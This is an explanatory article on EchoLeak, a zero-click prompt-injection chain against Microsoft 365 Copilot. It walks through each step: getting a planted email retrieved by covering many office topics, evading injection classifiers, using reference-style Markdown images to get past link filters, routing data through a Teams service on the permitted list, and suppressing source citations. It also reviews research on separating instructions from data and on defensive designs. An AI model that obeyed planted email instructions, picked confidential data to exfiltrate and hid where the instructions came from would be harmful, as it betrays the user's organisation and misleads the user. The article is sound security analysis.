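# EchoLeak: the zero-click data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft's layered response

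## How can an email give orders to Microsoft 365 Copilot?

EchoLeak is a chain of security flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft sells to organisations for work with their email, documents and chats. Until Microsoft fixed the flaws in 2025, an attacker could send an employee one email that made Copilot pass internal data to the attacker's server, without the employee opening the email or clicking anything. Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found the chain, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and made it public that June. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The team, now Cato AI Labs at the network-security company Cato Networks, published three more chains against Copilot on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak.

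The EchoLeak email contained written instructions, and the language model inside Copilot, which reads text and writes the replies, followed them. The email needed no virus or malicious attachment.

### How Copilot answers a question

Businesses with a Microsoft 365 subscription get a basic version, Copilot Chat, at no extra cost. It answers from the public web and from files the user uploads. EchoLeak concerns the version sold under a paid licence, which adds the organisation's own material. Microsoft lists this as meetings, emails, chats, files "and more". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put sales of the paid version at more than 30 million seats in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* (2026). Microsoft gave no newer total in October, but Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reported that daily users had grown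 more than fivefold in a year. The audience is likely to widen further because customers no longer need an underlying Microsoft 365 subscription to buy the licence, according to Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026).

When an employee asks Copilot "What's the latest version of our product roadmap?", one of Microsoft's example questions, the language model has no knowledge of the roadmap because Microsoft does not train it on customers' files. Copilot therefore first searches the organisation's Microsoft 365 data through an interface called Microsoft Graph and gathers passages that seem relevant, perhaps from a slide deck, a Teams chat and two emails. It adds these passages to the question and sends everything to the model, a step Microsoft calls grounding. After the model writes a reply, Copilot processes it further, which Microsoft says includes security,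 compliance and privacy checks. The app then displays the reply, often as part of a web page in a browser.

An assistant that works this way is a retrieval assistant, and engineers call the method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model's context is all the text it sees when it writes an answer. According to Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), Copilot's context can hold the whole chat history, whatever Copilot has fetched through Microsoft Graph, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation.

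Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works. Ravia assumes a common design, in which software turns every stored passage into a point in an abstract space where texts of similar meaning lie close together. The question becomes a point too, and the search returns the passages nearest to it. If Copilot works roughly like this, an email enters the context because its wording resembles the question. This can happen even if the employee has never opened the email, and regardless of who sent it unless Microsoft adds a rule about senders.

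Copilot enforces access rights by reading only what the signed-in user may read, so a junior clerk cannot use it to see the board's files. That rule does not address the threat in this case. An employee is entitled to read both an email from a stranger and the confidential roadmap, so Copilot may put both into the same context without breaking any permission.

In 2025, Ravia identified the model behind Copilot's replies as OpenAI's GPT-4, but by October 2026, Millward reported, 90 per cent of Copilot queries went through an automatic mode that chooses among several models. The weakness that EchoLeak exploited is not specific to any one of them.

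### Why a model can take a document for an instruction

Most software keeps commands separate from data. A spreadsheet adding up a column of numbers won't follow instructions that someone has typed there as plain text. A language model has no such separation. Its makers train it to follow instructions in ordinary language, and it receives those instructions and all other text as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Microsoft explains that when a user asks for a summary of a web page, the application joins the page's text to the user's request and gives the model the combination.

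Developers insert markers to show where the user's words end and a document begins. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text, and training only makes it likely that the model will follow them. The model can't just ignore all requests in documents either, because emails consist largely of requests, and an employee who asks Copilot what a client wants needs it to understand them. The model should report the client's request without carrying it out. To do so, it must distinguish who wrote the request and whether they have the authority to instruct Copilot, which the wording may not reveal.

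In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls coining the term "prompt injection" for this mixing of trusted and untrusted text. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack on websites that exploits SQL, a language for database commands. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL that changes what the command does. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but language models offer no equally firm separation.

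In the simplest form of prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types text meant to override the rules a developer has given the model. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an AI reads, such as an email, and the AI follows it as if it were an instruction. As a harmless example, a baker could add a line to an online bread recipe, in white letters on a white background, asking any program that summarises the page to end with a sentence praising rye. A visitor who asks an assistant for a summary would then get that sentence too, without having asked for it or being able to see on the page where it came from.

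In a similar case, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, put invisible text on his own website telling AI models to portray him favourably. The Decoder reported that chatbots were praising him within days, though Roose could not rule out coincidence. He had also hidden a false claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT repeated it but labelled it humorous and untrue. Hidden text can therefore reach a model without the model presenting it as true. The outcome varies with the wording and the model, which is one reason defenders find this kind of attack hard to measure.

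Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), arguing that adding retrieval to a language model "blurs the line between data and instructions". They showed that an attacker with no access to a system could plant text where it was likely to find it, whereas earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker would be typing into the system. They demonstrated this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search assistant at the time, and found that instructions on a web page affected the assistant even when human visitors could not see them. They also tried the attack on code-completion tools and on applications they had built for the purpose.

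Two years before EchoLeak, they had already listed email as a carrier for instructions. They distinguished planted web pages, which a search has to find, from messages that an attacker sends directly to a victim's assistant. They also described a possible attack on personal assistants that read mail, have access to personal data and can send messages. Their paper mentions Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft had only just announced, as an example of how fast companies were building language models into other products.

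Microsoft also calls this technique a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA. In July 2025 it described the technique as an inherent risk of the way modern language models work, and as one of the most widely used in the AI vulnerabilities that outsiders report to it. Any text in the context may influence the reply, as it is meant to, so Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as when data leaves the organisation or the assistant takes an action the user did not intend. The sentence about rye does not meet that standard.

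### How a reply on a screen can send data out

Copilot's reply appears on the employee's screen, and an outside attacker cannot log in to read it. To steal data, the attacker needs an exfiltration channel, meaning any route by which data in Copilot's context can reach an outsider. EchoLeak used the formatting of the reply as this channel.

Language models commonly format their answers in Markdown, a notation that marks headings, bold type and links with ordinary punctuation. The web page that displays the answer converts the notation into formatted text. A Markdown link consists of the words to display and the address behind them, and an image is written almost the same way, with an exclamation mark in front. Both can be written in more than one way, so a filter meant to remove them has to recognise every variant.

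When someone opens a link, the browser sends the part of the address after the site's name to the site's server, which can record it. Search engines receive search terms this way. If a model writes a link whose address includes a line from a confidential document, anyone who clicks the link sends that line to the server's owner.

Images remove the need for a click, because a browser requests every image on a page as it builds the page, without asking the user. Newsletter senders have long used this to learn when someone opens a message, by including a tiny image whose address is unique to each recipient. Any data in an image's address reaches the server with the request, even if the server returns no picture.

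Website owners can limit this with a content security policy (CSP), a list of the sites from which a page may load images and other resources. The browser blocks requests to any site not on the list, whatever the language model writes. Copilot's page had such a policy for images when Aim Labs examined it. The list, which Ravia reproduces, had a few dozen entries, mostly for Microsoft's own services such as Bing, SharePoint and Teams, and some entries covered every site under a given domain. A CSP doesn't control what an approved site does with a request, so data can leave through an approved site that fetches other addresses on a visitor's behalf, and EchoLeak's last step used such a service.

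### What "zero-click" means

Security researchers call an attack zero-click when it needs no action by the victim on the malicious item, such as opening an email, following a link, or approving a request. The term is best known from attacks on mobile phones, some of which compromise the device as soon as a message arrives. EchoLeak was zero-click in a weaker sense, because the email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question that caused the search to retrieve it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, notes that the attacker had to make retrieval likely when a user asked something innocuous. Ravia's claim that the attack did not rely "on any specific victim behavior" is fair if the emphasis is on "specific", since an employee who never used Copilot was safe from the attack.

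The same holds for the chains that Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, also calls zero-click. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that the victim did not have to open the message, click a link or grant a permission, but did have to make a legitimate request to Copilot. This condition offers little protection in practice, because Copilot is meant for asking ordinary questions, and training staff to be wary of suspicious emails does not help when nobody has to look at the email.

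### The conditions for a leak

Five days after writing about EchoLeak, Willison described the three conditions that together make such thefts possible, which he called the "lethal trifecta": an AI system has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker can influence, and it can communicate with the outside. A system that lacks any one of these cannot leak data in this way. For example, an assistant that has access to private data but reads only its owner's files receives no instructions from an attacker.

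Copilot had all of them in 2025. Microsoft Graph brought private data into its context, along with outside text, because anyone who knows an employee's address can send them an email. Data could leave through image URLs. Microsoft also lists other routes, including links that the user clicks and tools through which an assistant can act directly, such as one that writes to a public code repository. Another is a covert channel, in which an outsider learns a single bit by observing whether the assistant used a tool at all.

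Willison names more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this type of data theft since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and an earlier version of Microsoft's own Copilot. He writes that vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the data's route out, which left the model as open to injected instructions as before. He expects little from products that promise to detect injected instructions, since a determined attacker can keep rewording a message until it gets past a filter that catches 95 per cent of attacks.

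The other two conditions are hard for a mail assistant to give up. Reading private mail is a large part of what customers pay for, and a mailbox that accepted nothing from strangers would be of limited use to a business. Users can now turn off a setting, which Microsoft calls Work IQ, to stop Copilot from consulting work data. Copilot then retrieves neither the confidential file nor the planted email, but it also can't find the product roadmap.

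## How did EchoLeak get data out of Copilot?

In this invented example, Marta prepares bids at an engineering firm in early 2025, before Microsoft fixed Copilot. A stranger emails her overnight, and she does not open the message. The next day she asks Copilot to summarise the firm's draft bid for a hospital contract, and the summary includes the price. Later, in the same chat, she asks how many days of holiday she can carry over into next year. As Copilot's answer appears on her screen, the price of the bid goes to the stranger's server.

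Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attacker who cannot sign in to Copilot and has no accomplice in the firm, but can email someone there who uses Copilot at least occasionally. The email is plain text with no malware, so they assume it gets through the spam filter. They worked only from published material and did not reproduce the attack, so their paper helps explain Aim Labs' account but does not confirm it.

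Microsoft had several safeguards to stop such an email from leaking data, and Aim's researchers had to get past each one. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Fortune (2025) that the team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot.

### An email that seems to address a person

The email first had to get past Microsoft's classifiers against cross-prompt injection, which are programs that have learned from examples to tell probable attacks from harmless text. Microsoft offers developers one such classifier, Prompt Shields, which it trained on known injection techniques in several languages. When Prompt Shields flags a text, the application has to block it or take some other defensive action.

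Crude prompt injections name the assistant or tell it to ignore its earlier instructions. The EchoLeak email read as guidance for the employee who received it, and never mentioned Copilot, assistants or AI. Ordinary office mail is full of requests, so a classifier that stopped every message that reads this way would leave Copilot with little to work on.

Ravia considers an email like this inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible. He attributes the failure to training data, because collections of real injections are scarce while attackers can vary the topic, tone and language almost without limit. His team observed that the email got through, but his explanation is an inference, since they tested Copilot from outside.

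The instructions in the email were disguised by being worded as if for Marta rather than Copilot. If she had opened it, she would probably have taken it for long and rather repetitive office guidance. Reddy and Gujral, like some press reports, write of "hidden instructions", which may suggest invisible text of the kind Kevin Roose put on his website, but Ravia describes nothing like that.

### An email for many questions

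Getting past the classifier would have achieved nothing if Copilot had never fetched the email. As Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) explain in *SearchInject*, a planted instruction can affect an assistant only after the page that carries it enters the model's context. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tried 11 standard test collections for search systems and found that malicious text never came up for natural questions unless someone had tailored it to the search. Copilot's search was therefore an obstacle for the attacker, although Microsoft had not built it as a safeguard.

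Ravia assumes that Copilot searches by meaning, and he explains on that basis how his team overcame this obstacle. In such a search, a program called an encoder assigns each passage a point, which is a long list of numbers called an embedding. Aim Labs experimented with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, an encoder that produces 1,536 numbers for every text.

To compare two texts, the search treats their lists as arrows from a common starting point and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

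similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows. For the two-number lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both arrows have length 1, so the score is 0.6. According to OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings*, scores run from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the texts are more similar. The passages nearest to the question have the highest scores.

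Marta's question about holidays points in roughly the same direction as the firm's leave policy and away from a passage about hospital boilers. A short email on one subject is also a single arrow, so Copilot will retrieve it only for questions that point in a similar direction, which are a small share of what an employee might ask. The email must also outscore most of the firm's genuine documents on the subject. An attacker could study the firm and guess what its staff are likely to ask, but Ravia says this gives a relatively poor retrieval rate.

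His alternative, which he calls RAG spraying, is to cover many directions at once. The attacker can send many emails on different subjects, or one very long email, which the search system cuts into chunks that each get their own embedding. Aim Labs chose the long email, presented each section as a guide to a different office matter, such as onboarding, common HR questions or leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions in every section. Marta's question lands near the section on leave, so Copilot fetches that section.

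In Aim's demonstration, this was enough for Copilot to retrieve the email in response to questions on various topics. Ravia does not say how many questions the team tried or how often Copilot retrieved the email, so the demonstration shows that the method worked, but not how reliable it would have been in a real mailbox full of other documents Copilot could retrieve instead.

The team had also explored a subtler method. Ravia reasoned that small changes to a text's characters might move its embedding a long way while leaving it readable to a language model. An attacker could then repeat one message in many altered copies, with embeddings scattered across the space of possible questions. In a side test with OpenAI's encoder, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the encoder's score for the pair "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science".

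A score of 0.7 is low on this encoder's scale. In *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports a score of 0.7007 between a sentence about a recession and one about tulips. Another treats anything below 0.8 as unrelated and trusts a match only above 0.9, but warns that these are rough values. By that standard, the encoder had scored a text and its slightly altered copy about as low as two unrelated texts.

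This supports half of Ravia's idea. He reports no measurement of the other half, whether a language model would still understand and follow the altered copy. An embedding that moves away from the original also may not move towards a question anyone asks. To place the copies well, the attacker would need to know which encoder Copilot uses. Aim Labs did not know this, so it left the method out of EchoLeak and relied on the plain list of office subjects.

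Microsoft's documentation broadly supports Ravia's assumption that Copilot searches by meaning. An earlier version of *Semantic index for Copilot* describes an index that covers the user's mailbox and finds related material among billions of vectors. It also describes keyword matching and a ranking based partly on the user's connections with colleagues. The current version describes a "lexical and semantic index", which matches words as well as meanings. Neither version identifies the encoder or explains how Copilot combines the scores.

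So the list of office subjects may have worked partly through plain keywords. A section headed with the subject of leave would match Marta's question under either kind of search, so we can't tell from Aim's result which kind found the email. Copilot still retrieved the email in the demonstration, although a ranking based on close colleagues might have been expected to push a stranger's message further down the list.

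Zhou and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, propose a filter for this step. It scores each search result for relevance, signs that someone has manipulated the search, and text that looks like an instruction, and it holds back suspicious results before they reach the model. They set the threshold so that the filter wrongly held back no more than 0.5 per cent of clean results in a calibration set, then evaluated it with 300 further queries. They limit their conclusion to the families of attack text they had already used in development. An email that reads as ordinary guidance to staff would be a hard test for the filter, because two of its three signals depend on something out of the ordinary.

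### The model chooses what to steal

Copilot now sends the model Marta's question about holidays, along with the morning's bid summary, passages from the firm's real leave policy and one section of the stranger's email. That section instructs the model to find the most sensitive item in its context and put it in a web address on the attacker's server.

The attacker has never heard of the hospital contract. In an ordinary break-in he would have to find the right folder and work out which files mattered, but here the model does both because it can read business documents and judge what is confidential. Ravia calls this a double-edged sword because the ability that makes GPT-4 useful for office work also makes it good at following an attacker's complicated, loosely worded instructions. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*,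 Aim said the attack worked in single-question conversations as well as longer ones.

Ravia mentions no Microsoft safeguard at this step. Copilot's access rights did not prevent this, because Marta is allowed to read both the bid and her own mail. Aim Labs calls it a scope violation when an outsider's text draws on inside data in this way, and Ravia considers this the core red flag in the chain.

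### Another way to write a link

The attacker now has to get the bid price out of the firm. The simplest way is to have Copilot's answer include a link to the attacker's site, with the price in the URL.

Microsoft had foreseen this kind of leak. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers before the user could click them, and was supposed to leave only links to safe targets, such as internal pages. Microsoft classes such blocking as a deterministic defence, meaning one that guarantees a specified attack cannot succeed. Microsoft had introduced a block after an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported that data could leak through Markdown images, and then took similar steps against other routes, including certain untrusted links.

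Copilot's filter recognised the usual Markdown notation for links, in which the address directly follows the words of the link. But Markdown also allows a second notation, which the manual for the document converter Pandoc calls a reference link. The writer attaches a short label to the words and gives the address next to the same label elsewhere in the document. This keeps long addresses out of the paragraphs, and the reader sees the same clickable words on the finished page.

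When the model wrote its link in this second notation, the filter left it in place. Ravia lists several variants of the notation that also got through. The program that displayed the answer turned every legal notation into a working link, but the filter removed links written in only some of them.

The team now had a complete attack, but it only worked if the user clicked a link. Marta would have been more likely to click this link than one in a stranger's email, because it came from her employer's own assistant, in answer to a question she had just asked. She might still have ignored it, and then the price would have stayed in the firm.

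### An image in place of the link

The team replaced the link with an image so that no click was needed. The second notation also works for images, and Copilot's filter had the same gap for them. As soon as Marta's browser displays the answer, it tries to fetch the image from an address that contains the price.

The content security policy should have stopped the attack at this point, because the attacker's site was not on Microsoft's list of permitted image sources and the browser would not contact it. Unlike the classifier and the link filter, this safeguard did not depend on recognising a malicious email or an unusual notation.

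### Through a service on the permitted list

The team therefore looked for a permitted site that would pass the data on. A browser loading an image won't run code that arrives in its place and, according to Ravia, won't follow a redirect to another site either. So the permitted server would have to make the onward request itself.

SharePoint, Microsoft's service for company websites and shared files, looked promising because any customer, including an attacker, can create a site there, and the policy allowed every address under SharePoint's domain. But SharePoint Online no longer lets site owners run their own code on its servers, so the attacker could not write a page that forwarded whatever it received. The team eventually found a SharePoint function that accepts an outside address and fetches its contents from Microsoft's side so that a page can display them.

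This gave them a second complete attack, which didn't require the victim to click a link. It worked only if she had connected to her SharePoint account and accepted the attacker's invitation to his site. Marta would have had to join a site she had never heard of, which firms warn their staff against.

The team then found a service in Microsoft Teams that also fetched outside addresses but needed no invitation, which completed the zero-click version. Marta's browser requests the supposed image from Teams, and the policy permits the request. The Teams service then fetches the attacker's address, which contains the price of the bid. His server logs the address, and he reads the price in the log.

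Reddy and Gujral class the last step as server-side request forgery, a long-known type of flaw, unrelated to language models, in which an attacker gets someone else's server to make a request for him. They leave open whether the attacker's log would show the request coming from Microsoft's servers or from the victim's own internet address. Ravia describes the service as making the request, which implies Microsoft's servers. If so, a firm that monitored its own network would have seen only a connection from Marta's computer to Teams, one of thousands that day.

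Aim Labs claims that EchoLeak is the first zero-click attack on a widely used AI product that neither limits which data can be stolen nor depends on specific victim behavior. Ravia acknowledges that earlier attacks also stole data, but says they either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious document or could take only a narrow range of data. Willison calls EchoLeak an "extended variant" of data thefts already seen in other products. The two accounts are compatible, since the version with the link fits Willison's description, and Aim's main additions were a way to get the email retrieved without the user's help and a way around the image policy.

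### An answer without its source

Copilot normally cites the documents it uses, which gave Marta one last chance to notice something wrong. If its answer about carrying over holidays had cited an email from an outside address, she might have wondered why.

The email also told its reader, on the pretext of compliance rules, never to refer to the message, and Copilot's answer left it out. Ravia counts Copilot's source references among the safeguards the attack overcame, alongside the classifiers, the link filter and the image policy. Since an instruction in the email could suppress the reference, the model seems to have influenced which sources the answer named.

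Marta would therefore have seen an answer about holidays, perhaps with an image that failed to load. Reddy and Gujral compare the effect to an ordinary broken link or image. The email would still have been in her mailbox, but nothing on the screen would have led her or a later investigator to look for it.

### What could leak

The attack could take whatever was in the model's context at that moment, as Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* also explains. It could not take documents Marta didn't have permission to open, or documents she could open that had not entered the context.

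Ravia reports that the model picks from material already in its context, a narrower claim than Reddy and Gujral's, which is that the email could make Copilot access internal files and send out their contents. On his account, the stranger could not request a particular file. What he got depended on what Marta had asked and on the subjects he used to get his email retrieved, since a question about leave mostly brings in documents about leave. The bid was exposed because she had discussed it earlier in the same chat. Web addresses also have practical length limits, so a single image is better suited to leaking a price, a password or a few sentences than a long report.

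EchoLeak broke confidentiality, which security specialists normally define as keeping data unreadable to outsiders. Aim Labs describes the result as the complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity", but "integrity" normally means that nobody has tampered with the data, and Ravia's report describes no change to the firm's files.

Aim's two accounts also disagree about whether a careful customer could have avoided the risk. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented it. Aim's shorter summary page attributes the risk to Copilot's default configuration, and adds that organisations could set Copilot to ignore external emails or could protect documents with data-loss-prevention tags. Microsoft also wrote in July 2025 that customers could use a data-loss-prevention policy to stop Copilot from summarising labelled files.

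The summary page is the more plausible of the two. If the firm had set Copilot to ignore outside mail, Copilot would never have passed the stranger's instructions to the model, and if the firm had labelled the bid, Copilot might have declined to summarise it. Few firms would have had a reason to do either before the attack became public. Ignoring outside mail would also have stopped Marta from asking Copilot what the hospital had written about the contract.

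## Why could an outside email reach inside data?

Copilot broke no access rule in EchoLeak, since Marta is allowed to read both her mail and the hospital bid. The price still leaked because no rule covered a stranger's text determining what Copilot did with the firm's document.

### Scope violation

By Ravia's definition, a scope violation occurs when an attacker's instructions, arriving in untrusted input, make the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He considers this a breach of the principle of least privilege, the rule that a program or person should have only the access their task requires. He argues that an email from outside has low privilege, so it should not be able to reach the firm's own data.

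The definition depends heavily on consent, which software cannot easily check. Suppose the hospital emails to ask whether the delivery dates in the firm's project plan still hold, and Marta tells Copilot to draft an answer. The hospital's text now directs the model to an internal document, as she wants. If a stranger sends the same sentence and Copilot picks it up while she is asking about holidays, she does not want the model to open the plan. A program that examined only the email could not tell these cases apart, because they differ in what Marta asked for.

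### The confused deputy

Ravia compares the model to a "suid" program. On Unix and similar operating systems, an administrator can mark a program to run with its owner's rights instead of those of the person who starts it. For example, users cannot edit the file that holds everyone's passwords, but the program for changing passwords can, and it is supposed to change only the password of the user who started it. A user who steers such a program towards other data gains rights that nobody gave them. In Ravia's analogy, the email is a program with few rights, and the model is the suid program that reads protected data on its behalf.

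The name for this kind of problem in computer security comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to the directory where it recorded usage statistics, which also held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the records.

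Hardy concluded that the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Making the compiler refuse that one file name would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and might later hold more. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

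EchoLeak resembles this story in that Copilot had rights the stranger lacked and every permission check passed. But Hardy's customer ran the compiler himself, whereas the stranger never used Copilot. Copilot ran for Marta, with only her authority, but took instructions from both her and the stranger. Hardy's remedy is also hard to apply to Copilot. The compiler's programmers knew which part of their code wrote the statistics and which part wrote the customer's output, so they could give each part the right authority. A language model computes its reply from the whole context at once, with no record of which sentence led it to write a web address.

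In the UK National Cyber Security Centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director there, calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason. He considers the popular comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed completely. Programmers can fix both SQL injection and an ordinary confused deputy, but he expects that developers using language models can only reduce the likelihood of prompt injection and the damage it does.

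His article repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, Copilot would have lost access to the bid as soon as the stranger's email entered the context. David C applies the rule to tools, such as one that sends mail. EchoLeak used only a formatted reply, not a tool of that kind, so a designer would also have to treat loading an image as a privilege.

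Access control determines who may read a file, but Copilot also needed a rule about which sources may influence what happens to which data. Security researchers call the general property information-flow integrity, which means that untrusted input does not affect anything that should depend only on trusted input. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they describe as the first formal definition of a program free from confused-deputy attacks, and worked out how that definition relates to information-flow integrity.

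### Can the model keep instructions and data apart?

Copilot would not need a separate rule if a model reliably followed its user and only read everything else. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, show how this can fail without an attacker. They simulated an email client using Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, and told the model to summarise emails and never act on requests inside them. One email, a friendly note about a team event, asked its recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model called the function for sending mail.

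They then built a test of 9,160 items, each with a task, a text to work on and a short unrelated question called a probe. In one item the task is to judge whether a passage about a product launch sounds positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", is very unlikely to appear unless the model answers the probe. The researchers ran each item twice, with the probe among the instructions and then inside the text, and calculated:

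separation = (probes answered among the instructions but not in the text) / (probes answered among the instructions)

If a model answers 80 probes when they are placed among the instructions, and still answers 60 of those when they are placed in the text, its score is 20/80, or 25 per cent. A model that always kept instructions and text apart would score 100 per cent.

The nine models, all from 2023 and 2024, scored between 13.3 and 73.2 per cent. GPT-4 scored 20.8 per cent, well below the older GPT-3.5 at 56.6. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models scored higher because they struggled to do two tasks at once. A prompt that marked the text and told the model not to obey it raised GPT-4's score to 95.3 per cent. Even with that prompt, GPT-4 answered hundreds of probes it should have ignored. GPT-4 had also helped to write the test, which may have favoured it.

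Further training had a greater drawback. It raised the average separation score of the seven other models from 37.5 to 95.5 per cent, but reduced the share of probes they answered when they should have from 67.8 to 50 per cent. These scores come from matching words, which *SecOPD* (2026) criticises because it can overstate how often a model obeys. The expected word may occur inside a longer one, or the model may quote a planted instruction without following it.

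Newer models still make such mistakes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to plant instructions for 13 leading models. They had to cause a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the reply the user would see, as the EchoLeak email did. They succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3 per cent of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lower rate is one success in 200 attempts, and an attacker can send many emails.

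In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (October 2026), Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah measured the opposite confusion, where a model mistakes the user's words for part of a document. They gave 20 models a passage to edit, followed on the next line by a casual remark such as a complaint about a bad night's sleep. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited passage. Markers around the passage cut the rate from 32 to 11.7 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol and from 19 to 2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

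Both rates fell to zero when the researchers also told the models to leave out anything beyond the markers, but no one was trying to defeat that instruction. Without markers, remarks that suited their surroundings, such as a code comment typed below code, misled Opus 4.8 in 56 per cent of cases, though these remarks differed from the casual ones in meaning as well as style.

The effect of style fits an explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). Developers label each part of a model's input with a role, such as user or tool output, and intend the model to give some roles more authority than others. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify from a model's internal activity which role it assigned to a piece of text. They trained the probe on identical passages under different labels, so that it could learn only the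 effect of the label. In conversations, the probe classified text that sounded like a user as the user's, even when the text was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where this confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest.

Better training may reduce such errors, but Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot guarantee their absence. Their argument starts from the fact that a model turns each token into the same list of numbers wherever the token comes from. Suppose an ideal judge sees one such internal representation and must decide whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The judge's lowest possible error rate is:

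error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical patterns of representations and 1 if the patterns never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Some overlap is certain for single tokens, since the word "please" occurs in both instructions and emails. The paper assumes, without proving it, that there is also overlap in later stages of the model's computation, where each representation also reflects the surrounding text.

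Their theorem also covers a narrower failure than EchoLeak. Under the theorem, such a model cannot guarantee that it will make the same decision, such as refusing a request or authorising a tool, when someone re-encodes the same content, for instance by swapping characters. The EchoLeak email was written in plain office prose and did its damage through its meaning. The theorem therefore rules out one kind of guarantee but does not predict how often an email like the stranger's will work.

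It does not apply to designs that enforce the separation. Pant and colleagues list three: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, hard limits on which parts of the input can affect which, and a mechanism outside the model that decides what the model may do. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a change within the model, which gives the same word a different list of numbers depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. This removes the overlap for single tokens, but both kinds of text still go through the same later layers.

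### Designs that isolate sources

Scope isolation prevents content from an untrusted source from influencing what happens to data from a trusted one. A company that buys its model from someone else can build this isolation into the software around the model. Each way of doing so makes some ordinary requests harder to fulfil, because employees often need to compare outside messages with internal documents.

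The simplest way is to exclude outside mail from retrieval, the setting Aim's summary page mentions. Marta would then get no useful answer to "Which suppliers have answered my request for a quote?" A milder version would let Copilot read an outside email only when the user points to it, which would have protected her holiday question. Neither version deals fully with outside text that has moved inside. If a colleague forwards the stranger's message or saves a client's attachment in the firm's shared files, a rule based on sender or storage location will treat it as internal.

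If Copilot processes each source in a separate model call, it can use outside mail without putting it in the same context as internal files. Marta might ask Copilot to "summarise this client's email and compare it with our contract". One call would read the email and another the contract, and the software would then have to combine the results. If it passed a free-text summary of the email to the call that reads the contract, the summary could still contain a planted instruction.

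A safer version passes on only restricted values, such as a date, an amount or a choice from a fixed list. Copilot could then report that the client wants delivery on 1 June and the contract promises 1 July. But it would miss the client's complaint that someone had promised an earlier date over the phone, unless the designers had added a field for such complaints.

Reddy and Gujral recommend a "strict" partition that keeps outside text from ever sitting inline with internal documents. However, the method they describe puts tags around the outside text and tells the model not to obey anything between them. The model still reads everything in one context, so this is weaker than separate calls, and the evidence above on markers applies here too.

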